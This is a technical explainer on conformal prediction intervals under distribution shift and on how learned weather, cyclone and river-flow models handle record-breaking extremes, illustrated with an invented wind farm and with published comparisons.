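Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive hours usually are not. If a storm has just caused a large error, the next error will probably be large too, so not every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely for it. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) add in *conformalForecast* that changes in the distribution and repeated refitting of the forecaster can also break exchangeability. Most operational forecasters face at least one of these problems.

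### Average coverage can hide failure in storms

Suppose the invented farm has 1,000 hours of forecasts, 50 of them in storms. The intervals contain the outcome in 875 of the 950 calmer hours and in 25 of the 50 stormy ones. Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, the promised 90%, but coverage is about 92% in calmer hours and only 50% in storms, when the operator most needs the interval.

Part of the problem is that split conformal prediction uses the same half-width for every forecast. Intervals of fixed size are often too narrow for hard cases and too wide for easy ones (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*). Conformalised quantile regression makes the width vary. The forecaster predicts a lower and an upper limit, and the error is how far the outcome falls outside them, and is negative if the outcome falls inside. The k-th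 smallest error then widens or narrows every interval by the same amount. This helps if the forecaster already gives wider limits in storms, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

Ideally, intervals would have 90% coverage for every combination of inputs, but Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani showed in 2021 that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. The records almost never include an hour with exactly the same wind speed, temperature and other readings as the hour being forecast, so they cannot rule out that outcomes at exactly those readings differ from outcomes at similar readings. To guarantee 90% coverage there for any distribution, a method's intervals must include each possible outcome at least 90% of the time. If outcomes can be anything from 0 to 100 MW, the intervals must be at least 90 MW wide on average, and if outcomes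 have no limits, the average width is infinite.

However, a guarantee is possible for each of a few groups. If the groups do not overlap, engineers can run split conformal prediction separately in each, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. With 50 held-out storm hours, the half-width for storms is the 46th smallest storm error. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the idea to overlapping groups, such as storms and winter nights, by fitting a threshold that depends on all the groups a case belongs to. The error in coverage shrinks with the square root of the average number of cases per group, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

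Engineers can also protect groups they have not named by raising the overall coverage level. Intervals that miss at most 0.5% of all hours miss at most 10% of the hours in any group that makes up 5% of the total, so a 99.5% guarantee overall is also a 90% guarantee for every such group. With only 99 held-out hours, however, the 99.5% interval is infinite. Neither method helps with icy hours if the engineers deleted them from the records, because the calibration cases then contain no icy-hour errors to rank, even though such hours may be common next winter.

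### How much coverage a change in conditions can cost

When future cases come from a different distribution, the total variation distance limits the damage. "The outcome falls inside its interval" is an event, so its probability can change by at most this distance. If δ is the distance between the old and new distributions,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − δ.

With 90% intervals and a distance of 0.3, coverage can fall to 60% at worst. It could also rise if the new conditions are easier to forecast. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) proves the inequality for the distributions of the errors alone, which is enough because coverage depends only on the errors.

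If 5% of next winter's hours are icy and the rest resemble the records, the distance between the winter and the records is at most 0.05. Coverage over the whole winter is then at least 85%, even if the intervals miss every icy hour. There may be no useful minimum for the icy hours alone. The distance of 0.2 calculated earlier for calm, moderate and windy hours doesn't imply 70% coverage during icy hours, because it leaves out the farm's output, which ice changes far more than it changes the mix of wind speeds.

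Siahkali and colleagues measured this kind of loss in image classifiers, for which conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of an interval. They calibrated the sets for 80% coverage, then altered the test images. For handwritten digits, coverage was 72% with the mildest alteration in their table and 24% with the strongest. More of the sets were also empty, which is a visible warning that a fixed half-width doesn't give, because the interval is still ±9 MW on the icy morning.

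The total variation distance is hard to estimate from data. Two samples of continuous errors have no values in common, so a direct comparison makes the distance 1 even if both samples come from the same distribution. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far the errors have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If F(z) and G(z) are the shares of old and new errors up to z, it is

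W = ∫ |F(z) − G(z)| dz.

Xu, Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough calibration cases, coverage changes by at most √(2LW), where L is the highest value of the old errors' probability density. If a new logging system rounds every error to the nearest 0.1 MW, the total variation distance between the continuous and rounded errors is 1, so the floor above is useless. But rounding moves the errors by only 0.025 MW on average, which is W. If L is 0.1 per MW, coverage therefore changes by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points.

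This bound requires errors from the new conditions, which the engineers know only after the outcomes arrive, and by then they could recalibrate instead. Correia and Louizos also give a bound that needs no outcomes, but it relies on scoring every possible label, which suits a classifier better than a forecaster of continuous quantities. Their main bounds concern the average loss over all levels from 0 to 100%, but they also derive some for a single level such as 90%.

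### Weighting the past errors

Instead of accepting the loss, engineers can make some past errors count for more. Suppose the new conditions change only how often each kind of input occurs. Each error then gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of the input's probability density in the new conditions to its density in the old ones. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighted errors restore the guarantee in this case.

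Suppose that 20% of the held-out hours at the invented farm are windy, and that an interval of ±10 MW covers 70% of windy hours and 95% of the others. Overall coverage is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%. If 40% of next month's hours are windy, coverage will fall to 85%. Weighting each windy error by 2 and each other error by 0.75 reproduces next month's mix. The 90th percentile of the weighted errors is above 10 MW, and using it as the half-width brings coverage back to 90%.

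The weights don't correct the intervals if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, as happens when ice stops the turbines in a strong wind. Adding temperature and humidity to the inputs would distinguish the icy hours, but if the records contain no icy hours, p_old is zero for those inputs and the ratio is undefined. Even when the ratio is defined, engineers usually have to estimate it, and the guarantee assumes that the estimate is correct.

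Xu, Xie and colleagues combine density-ratio weights with a training penalty for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. On six datasets, including traffic and epidemic data, they reduced the coverage gap to 3.2%, with intervals 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. The test data were unknown mixtures of the training sources. The method could therefore prepare a forecaster for more ice than usual, but only if at least one training source includes ice.

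Another option is to give recent errors more weight, on the assumption that the next hour will resemble the last few days more than last summer. Barber and colleagues proved a bound for this method in 2023. For each past case i, let δᵢ be the total variation distance between the sequence of cases as it is and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If w̃ᵢ is that case's share of the total weight, coverage is at least

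1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ δᵢ.

If half the weight is on cases with δᵢ = 0 and half on cases with δᵢ = 0.2, a 90% interval is guaranteed at least 80% coverage. The engineers have to choose the weights without looking at the data, and weighting alone provides no guarantee if even recent cases are unlike the next one.

Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. Suppose the latest error has weight 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. The method treats the unknown new error as infinite and gives it weight 1. The past weights never add up to more than 99, so the infinite value always has at least 1% of the total weight. A 99.5% interval is therefore infinite, however long the record is.

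### Adjusting the intervals after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success. Let errₜ be 1 if the interval at time t misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. The method replaces the fixed α with a level αₜ, which it updates by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

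With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the level αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss. After a miss at αₜ = 0.1, the next interval's target coverage is 90.45%.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T forecasts:

(share of misses) − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁) / (γT).

The level stays within or close to the range from 0 to 1. If it drops below 0, the interval becomes infinite and always contains the outcome, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and every forecast counts as a miss, so the level falls. The numerator therefore stays bounded as T grows, and the share of misses approaches α for any sequence of outcomes. With the values above and a year of hourly forecasts, coverage is within 2.1 percentage points of 90%.

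Uninformative intervals can meet this guarantee. A program that ignores the weather has exactly 90% coverage if it issues the interval 0 to 100 MW in nine hours out of ten and an empty interval in the tenth. Infinite intervals also occur in practice. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six methods on electricity demand in New South Wales. A version of adaptive conformal inference that tunes its own step size had an infinite average width, although its median width was 0.53, similar to the other methods. An operator could treat an infinite interval as a reason to withhold the forecast.

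A related method adjusts the width directly. In the form for forecasts τ steps ahead, whose outcomes arrive τ steps late, the amount c added to each side of the interval changes by

cₜ₊τ = cₜ₊τ₋₁ + η(errₜ − α).

If all outcomes and forecasts lie within a range of width b, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most (b + τη)/(ηT). For the invented farm, with b = 100 MW, η = 1 MW and forecasts 24 hours ahead, the difference over a year is at most 1.4 percentage points.

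Even so, the intervals can fail throughout an icy spell. Suppose that ice stops the farm for 60 hours, while the forecaster keeps predicting 95 MW for the next hour, with an interval that starts at ±9 MW. Each miss widens the interval by 0.9 MW on each side. After 60 misses, its lower end has fallen from 86 to 32 MW, still far above the true output of zero. Once the ice melts, each success narrows the interval by only 0.1 MW on each side, so it takes 540 successes in a row, more than three weeks, to return to its old width. The yearly miss rate still meets its target partly because those weeks have too few misses.

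With a step of 10 MW, the intervals would miss the first 10 icy hours and about one in ten after that. But in ordinary weather, each miss would make the next interval 18 MW wider.

### Correcting ensembles of weather forecasts

An ensemble of weather forecasts already implies an interval. If 5% of its members are below 12 °C and 5% are above 19 °C, its 90% interval is 12 to 19 °C. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested how often such intervals contain the outcome, then corrected them with an adaptive method. They examined forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour total rainfall from GenCast (a learned model from Google DeepMind), NeuralGCM and the ensemble version of AIFS. They used forecasts from 2021 only for calibration, tested on 2022 to 2024, and corrected each grid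 point separately.

In most cases the original intervals were too narrow, so their coverage five days ahead fell short of the target, but NeuralGCM's rainfall intervals were too wide at targets below 90%. After correction, average coverage for both variables met the 90% target almost exactly, and the method also worked from 1 to 15 days ahead. Coverage improved most where the original intervals were worst, such as NeuralGCM's rainfall over the Sahara and GenCast's temperatures over the Andes and India. The continuous ranked probability score hardly changed, so the correction did not reach the target by making the intervals needlessly wide.

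Asch and colleagues report that coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in a matter of days. This must be an average over many places, because coverage over seven daily forecasts at one place can only be a multiple of one seventh. Their convergence proof covers the update that changes the interval's width, but their experiments adjust the level, as Gibbs and Candès do. Wang and Girolimetto list no established long-run guarantee for the level-adjusting method when outcomes arrive several steps late. The measured coverage is therefore better evidence for the method than the proof.

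Most of the tests compare the intervals with values from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather, and the test of NeuralGCM's rainfall uses a satellite-based estimate. Coverage of thermometer and rain gauge readings could be different. AIFS had also already trained on data from 2021 to 2023. Separate corrections break the relations between places and between variables, so the corrected intervals do not provide complete weather scenarios for a grid planner's software.

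Results were weaker for extremes, which Asch and colleagues defined as outcomes above the 95th percentile for that place and date in past decades. The original intervals did worse on these cases than overall for every model and both variables. The correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures, though not to 90%, and improved coverage of extreme rainfall only marginally. The long-run guarantee doesn't apply to a subset of cases selected this way. The method also widens the interval equally at both ends, and Asch and colleagues expect that correcting each end separately would help.

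Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because the test selects cases by their outcome. Suppose a forecaster has no information about a particular day and correctly gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather. These intervals have 90% coverage, yet they miss every extreme case by definition. Low coverage on extremes can therefore come from limited information as well as from intervals that are too narrow given the information available. A fairer test would select days by the forecast, such as all days with a predicted 30% chance of extreme heat.

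Rainfall causes another difficulty in dry places, where the outcome and both ends of the interval are often zero. If 97% of 12-hour periods are dry, an interval from 0 to 0 mm has 97% coverage, even though it misses every period with rain. The only way to reduce this coverage to 90% is to issue some empty intervals. Asch and colleagues chose not to, so coverage for NeuralGCM's forecasts stayed too high in places such as Antarctica.

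### Electricity prices

Wang and Girolimetto compared five methods on electricity prices in New South Wales in April 2026. The market operator forecasts prices up to an hour ahead but attaches no intervals to the forecasts in this dataset. Wang and Girolimetto built 90% intervals from a calibration history of 192 errors, or two days, and corrected the two ends separately. The interval score in the table is the interval's width plus 20 times the size of any miss, so lower is better. The figures are averages over four forecast lengths from 15 to 60 minutes, with about 2,400 intervals for each length.

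| Method | Coverage | Mean width, AUD/MWh | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.5% | 53.0 | 89.1 |
| More weight on recent errors | 90.5% | 59.4 | 96.6 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 89.9% | 55.9 | 94.7 |
| Adaptive width (conformal PID) | 89.0% | 52.8 | 94.5 |
| Adaptive width, using links between forecast lengths | 88.9% | 47.2 | 90.2 |

All five methods came close to 90% coverage, and the simplest, split conformal prediction, had the best score. Because it used only two days of history, it could keep up with changing conditions to some extent. The method with the narrowest intervals scored slightly worse because the penalty for its misses outweighed the benefit of the narrower width. The choice of method also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Conformal PID had by far the narrowest intervals at 15 minutes, 26 AUD/MWh against 38 for split conformal prediction,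 but the widest at 60 minutes, 81 against 68. The test was mild, covering one month in which prices never exceeded 204 AUD/MWh, yet coverage over 100 consecutive intervals still varied noticeably.

More elaborate methods have brought small gains. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several adaptive methods and produces intervals for electricity demand in Ordos, China, that are 1.7 to 3.3% narrower than those of conformal PID. *Conformal Prediction for electricity price forecasting* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) averages conformal intervals with those of quantile regression in the Irish market. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the averaged intervals had an interval score of 38.37 for day-ahead prices, compared with 38.43 for the best single conformal method.

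In Agrawal and O'Sullivan's own study of British day-ahead prices in 2025, a standard benchmark model had 89.3% coverage over the year, the closest to 90% of any model they tested. But it covered only about three (6%) of the 52 hours with prices above £200 per MWh. Those hours made up only 0.6% of the year, so missing nearly all of them hardly affected average coverage.

Before conformal correction, one neural network's forecast intervals covered 12% of the spikes. The correction returned average coverage to 90% but raised coverage of the spikes only to 19%. It moves the upper limit by the same amount in every hour, and spikes are too rare to affect that amount much.

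Because these hours were again selected by their outcome, 90% is an unfair target. Even so, a quantile regression forest, which builds its intervals from actual past prices in similar conditions, did far better, covering 71% of the spikes. The combined forecasts of the network, the forest and the benchmark covered 65%, with no increase in average width and a better overall score. However, the forest's upper limit can never exceed the highest price in its training data. The highest price in the two previous years was £430, so the forest could not cover the 2025 peak of £620.

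### Cutting an interval at a physical bound

At the invented farm, a forecast of 95 MW ± 9 MW gives the interval 86 to 104 MW, but the farm cannot generate more than 100 MW. Engineers can cut the interval to 86 to 100 MW without losing any coverage. If C is the original interval, B the range that physics allows and y the outcome, y always lies in B, so

P(y lies in both C and B) = P(y lies in C).

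The cut interval is never wider than the original, and an infinite interval becomes 0 to 100 MW. If the original lies entirely outside the physical range, such as −12 to −3 MW, the cut leaves an empty interval. Coverage still does not fall, because the original could not have contained the outcome. Replacing the empty interval with the single value 0 cannot lower coverage and may raise it.

The argument requires a bound that always holds. If outcomes break it in 2% of hours, cutting the interval at the bound can lower coverage by up to 2 percentage points. Outcomes could break the bound if "output" means the grid meter reading, which can be slightly negative, or if the bound is the Betz limit calculated from a stuck wind gauge. Cutting at the farm's past maximum of 91 MW would be worse, because the interval would miss the outcome on the first windy day with every turbine in service.

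Intersecting two statistical intervals also reduces coverage. If each of two 90% intervals misses the outcome in a different 10% of hours, their overlap contains it in only 80% of hours. Engineers would have to start with two 95% intervals to guarantee 90% coverage for the overlap.

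## Testing forecasts of events beyond the training record

Conformal methods build their intervals from past errors, which include none from events larger than any yet recorded. Researchers have studied how models handle such events by testing them on records set after their training data ended, retraining them without the largest events, and giving them artificial inputs more extreme than any observed. Researchers disagree most about record-breaking weather.

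### Record-breaking weather in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, defined records using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For every land point outside Antarctica on a quarter-degree grid, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each calendar month over 1979–2017. Anything more extreme in the same month of 2018 or 2020 counts as a record, so 25 °C can be a record in March at a place that often reaches 35 °C in July.

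There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. A single heatwave can produce thousands of heat records because it covers many points for many hours. Still, only about one case in 1,100 was a heat record, so a model could get all of them wrong without much effect on its average score.

The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four issue a single forecast instead of an ensemble. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days, and the results for 2018 were similar.

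The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. They underestimated heat and wind records and forecast temperatures that were too high for cold records. For HRES, the error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and the underestimates of heat and wind records grew only slightly. The learned models also predicted fewer records than occurred, and they tended to fail on the same events. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if a soft cap near the most extreme training value limited their forecasts.

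### Why a perfect forecast falls short on record days

Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues). Both point out that models trained on squared error learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is always too low on days selected because the outcome was high.

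Suppose that on many days the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that a forecaster correctly predicts the mean, 38 °C, each time. The local record is 40 °C. It falls on 2.3% of these days, when the temperature is at least two standard deviations above the mean. For a threshold a standard deviations above the mean, the average shortfall on the selected days, in standard deviations, is

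φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)),

where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a and 1 − Φ(a) is the area under the curve beyond a. For a = 2 this is 0.0540 / 0.0228, or about 2.4. The forecast is perfect, but on record days it is 2.4 °C too low on average.

The shortfall also grows as days beat the record by more, from 3.3 °C on days that beat it by at least 1 °C to 4.2 °C on days that beat it by at least 2 °C. The increase is nearly linear, even though nothing caps the forecast. The growing underprediction that Zhang and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that the models cannot extrapolate.

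But the calculation doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same records. Wessel and colleagues argue that selecting record days favours HRES because it is a single run of a physical model and so doesn't shrink towards the average. That isn't enough to explain the difference. If HRES were a random draw from the same perfect distribution, its forecasts on record days would still average 38 °C, because the draw is independent of the weather that follows. They would fall short by the same 2.4 °C on average, and their root-mean-square error would be 2.6 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the mean forecast.

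HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, perhaps better information, a general tendency towards extremes, or reference data that favoured it. In Wessel and colleagues' results for 2022, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, while a random member of a perfect ensemble would be above the average about half the time.

Testing forecasts only on record days rewards a forecaster that is biased towards extremes. If the forecaster in the example adds 1 °C to every forecast, its shortfall on record days drops to 1.4 °C, but its root-mean-square error over all days rises from 1 °C to 1.4 °C.

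### Scoring the tail on every day

A fair test has to count the false alarms too. The continuous ranked probability score compares a forecast's whole distribution with the outcome. If F(z) is the forecast probability of a value up to z, and x is the outcome, the score is the integral over all z of

(F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})²,

where 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted version integrates only over values above a threshold u, such as the old record, but averages the result over all days. Lower is better.

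Suppose the record is 40 °C and the temperature is 42 °C on one day in ten and 38 °C on the others. Suppose also that the available information does not show which days will reach 42 °C. The table gives the threshold-weighted scores of three forecasts.

| Forecast, repeated every day | Score on record days | Score on other days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 42 °C, 90% chance of 38 °C | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
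| Always 38 °C | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Always 42 °C | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Scoring all days gives the correct probabilities the best score, whereas scoring only record days makes the useless forecast of 42 °C every day look perfect. The Brier score works similarly but depends only on the forecast probability that the record is broken. It is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't.

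### The records of 2022

Van Velthoven and colleagues used both scores to compare four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The four were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They defined records using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2021 at 1.5-degree grid spacing.

With ERA5 as the reference, all four ensembles beat ECMWF's on heat and cold records at every lead time tested, from two to ten days. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. By day ten, the advantage had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the four were 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

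Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps scaled to how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the advantage for heat two days ahead grew to between 55 and 62%, but only 28 cases of such heat occurred, some probably in the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble gave this heat about eight times the probability that its frequency justified, so most of the advantage came from days when no such heat occurred. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary score, which covers the whole distribution, was 18% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble.

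The evidence for cold is stronger. Cold two standard deviations beyond the record occurred in 203 cases, and all four learned ensembles also scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on those cases. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score on them was 0.38 °C, about half ECMWF's 0.74 °C. For wind this far beyond the record, two of the learned ensembles that were better than ECMWF's at two days were slightly worse by day ten.

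Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, on a quarter-degree grid and up to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, called WeatherGen. The reference was HRES-fc0, the analysis of current conditions from which HRES starts each forecast. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for heat records were 24% better than those of ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen's were 21% better. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the learned ensembles.

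A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, fitted on its 2018 and 2019 forecasts, reduced its share of such misses to between 9% and 16%. But the ensemble's Brier score for records improved by only 14%, so the correction closed just part of the gap.

### How the choice of reference reverses rankings

No dataset gives the true temperature everywhere. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both combine observations with a version of ECMWF's physical model, but HRES-fc0 uses a newer version on a finer grid. On the quarter-degree grid in 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 heat records and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

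To measure the effect on rankings, Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the single forecasts for 2020. The table shows the root-mean-square error two days ahead for a fixed set of events that broke records in ERA5. The ranges cover GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

| Records | HRES, against ERA5 | Learned models, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES-fc0 | Learned models, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
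| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

For record heat and cold, the learned models perform better than HRES when ERA5 is the reference but worse when HRES-fc0 is, even though the forecasts and events are the same. This reversal also appears in temperature errors over all cases, so it isn't specific to records.

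In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. This is standard practice because it avoids penalizing any system for systematic differences between the datasets. It corresponds to comparing the second column of numbers in the table with the third, and HRES does better in every row. The temperature result therefore depends heavily on this choice. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring them all against HRES-fc0, and HRES still did better on records. But HRES-fc0 comes from the same system as HRES, so the two may share errors.

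The learned ensembles' scores also depend on the reference. With HRES-fc0 as the reference, three of the four ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble on heat just beyond the old record, although nearly all of them regained their advantage at higher thresholds. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. In Wessel and colleagues' tests, switching to ERA5 removed most of the two operational learned ensembles' advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

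Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, each with its own record from 1979 to 2017. This check is more independent, though not fully, because both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 use these stations' readings. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, while WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. Still, 50 to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for ECMWF's.

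### The weaknesses that remain

The selection effect removes one argument for a soft cap on the learned models' forecasts, but a cap could still exist. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. According to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), Zhang and Engelke suspect that the newer ensembles have similar limits and are now testing them.

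Wind is the strongest remaining evidence against the single-forecast models. HRES had smaller errors than they did on observed wind records two, five and ten days ahead, against both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, but this result depends on how the cases are chosen. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead selected cases in which both HRES and a learned model had predicted a wind record, which avoids selecting by outcome, the learned models were more accurate against ERA5 and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

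Machine-learned ensembles show a similar weakness with tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But FGN and GenCast generally underestimated peak winds relative to HRES-fc0, while the average bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%.

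ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model trained on it can learn to forecast weak peak winds even for storms within the range of its training data. Weak peak winds are therefore not necessarily a failure to extrapolate. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric data, forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model.

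The selection effect also doesn't help someone who has only a single forecast. If a city issues heat warnings when the forecast passes 40 °C, the perfect mean forecast of 38 °C never triggers one, although the record is broken on 2.3% of those days, so the city needs a forecast of the probability that the record will be broken.

Finally, a local record may not be new to a global model, whose training data may contain no 40 °C days in London but many in Spain. Zhang and colleagues call a case out-of-distribution if at least one variable is outside its past range at that place. This is the bounding box again, drawn separately for each place and month, so such a case may be ordinary for the model as a whole. Whether a detector would flag these cases is a separate question from how good the forecasts are.

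### Removing the strongest storms from training

A cleaner experiment is to train the same model twice, with and without the extremes, and compare the two versions on the same events. The selection effect applies equally to both, so it can't explain a difference between them.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, could forecast "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They trained some versions on all ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same data without cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the three strongest on the five-point scale. They then tested the models on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

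Versions of the model trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown which ones lacked those storms. But the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, according to an announcement by the research group, envfluids. It did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, because it could apply what it had learned from those in other basins.

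This is good evidence that FourCastNet failed to extrapolate, but the test was severe. Categories 3 and 4 were also missing from the training data, so the model had to go from category 2, with sustained winds up to 177 km/h, to category 5, which starts at 252 km/h. FourCastNet produces a single forecast, and a newer ensemble model might still give a category 5 storm some probability.

Models may predict some record-breaking local events well because they have learned from similar events in other regions. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could do so because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls this kind of transfer "translocation". Translocation requires a similar event somewhere in the training data, so it can't help with an event that is unprecedented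 everywhere.

The rainfall generator StormGen gave a more encouraging result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), the researchers set a boundary for extreme combinations of storm duration and peak intensity, and trained StormGen without the 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each excluded storm from its initial rainfall, and many of them fell beyond the boundary.

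The two results are compatible because StormGen had an easier task. The researchers told it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to recognise from current weather that one is coming. The boundary also concerned combinations of properties, so the training data could include long storms and intense storms even if no single storm was both. The experiment shows that a learned model can generate storms beyond its training data, which is useful for planning flood defences, but it does not show that the model can predict when such a storm will happen.

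Engineers can run the same experiment on a smaller forecaster. At the invented wind farm, they could train a second model only on hours with wind of 18 m/s or less, then test it on the windier hours. The test needs no new data because the records already include those hours. If the second model fails, the original may fail in the same way above 24 m/s, the strongest wind in its records.

### The ceiling in river-flow models

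Models that predict river flow from rainfall often use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads the weather day by day and keeps an internal state, which lets it account for snow and wet soil from earlier weeks. In the usual design, the last step computes the flow as a weighted sum of n internal values h₁ to h_n:

y = b + w₁h₁ + … + w_n h_n.

The functions that produce the internal values keep each of them between −1 and 1. The output therefore always satisfies

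y < b + |w₁| + … + |w_n|,

regardless of how much rain falls. In an invented network with b = 0.5 and weights of 2, −1.5 and 1, the output stays below 5. If the average flow is 3 mm a day (the water leaving the river basin, spread over its area) with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the network can never predict more than 3 + 5 × 4 = 23 mm a day.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM on 196 river basins in Switzerland, then gave it artificial storms of increasing intensity. The network could not predict flows above a theoretical limit, which they found was well below the most extreme flows in the training data. It therefore could not reproduce the largest floods it was trained on, whereas a deliberate cap at the historical maximum would have allowed those floods.

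Other work is more favourable to LSTMs. *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* reports that they remained relatively accurate on rare floods compared with two conventional models. *Investigating the Upper Limit of ML-Based Stochastic Discharge Simulations*, an abstract from the risk-modelling company Moody's (Jankowfsky, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), cites the team's earlier work, in which LSTMs trained on enough river gauges extrapolated well to simulated rainfall.

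These findings can all be true, because the ceiling matters only when the flow approaches it. Training on more and larger floods can increase the weights and so raise the ceiling, but more data can't remove it from this design. The past floods used to compare errors may never be large enough to reach the ceiling, but the artificial storms are.

Adding physics to a machine-learned model can help with extreme events. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza et al., 2025) compared an LSTM with hybrids, which combine a network with a conventional river model. The LSTM and the hybrids performed similarly in most cases, but the hybrids had slightly smaller errors in the most extreme cases and could predict higher peak flows.

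An engineer can easily calculate the ceiling before a model goes into service by adding up the absolute values of the final weights, adding b, and converting the result to physical units. If the ceiling is below a flood that the operator has to plan for, the model is unsuitable, however well it scores on past data. A ceiling above that flood doesn't prove the model is suitable, because the internal values may never all reach their extremes together, so the practical limit can be lower than the theoretical one. Increasing the rainfall step by step, as Baste and colleagues did, shows where the forecast levels off.

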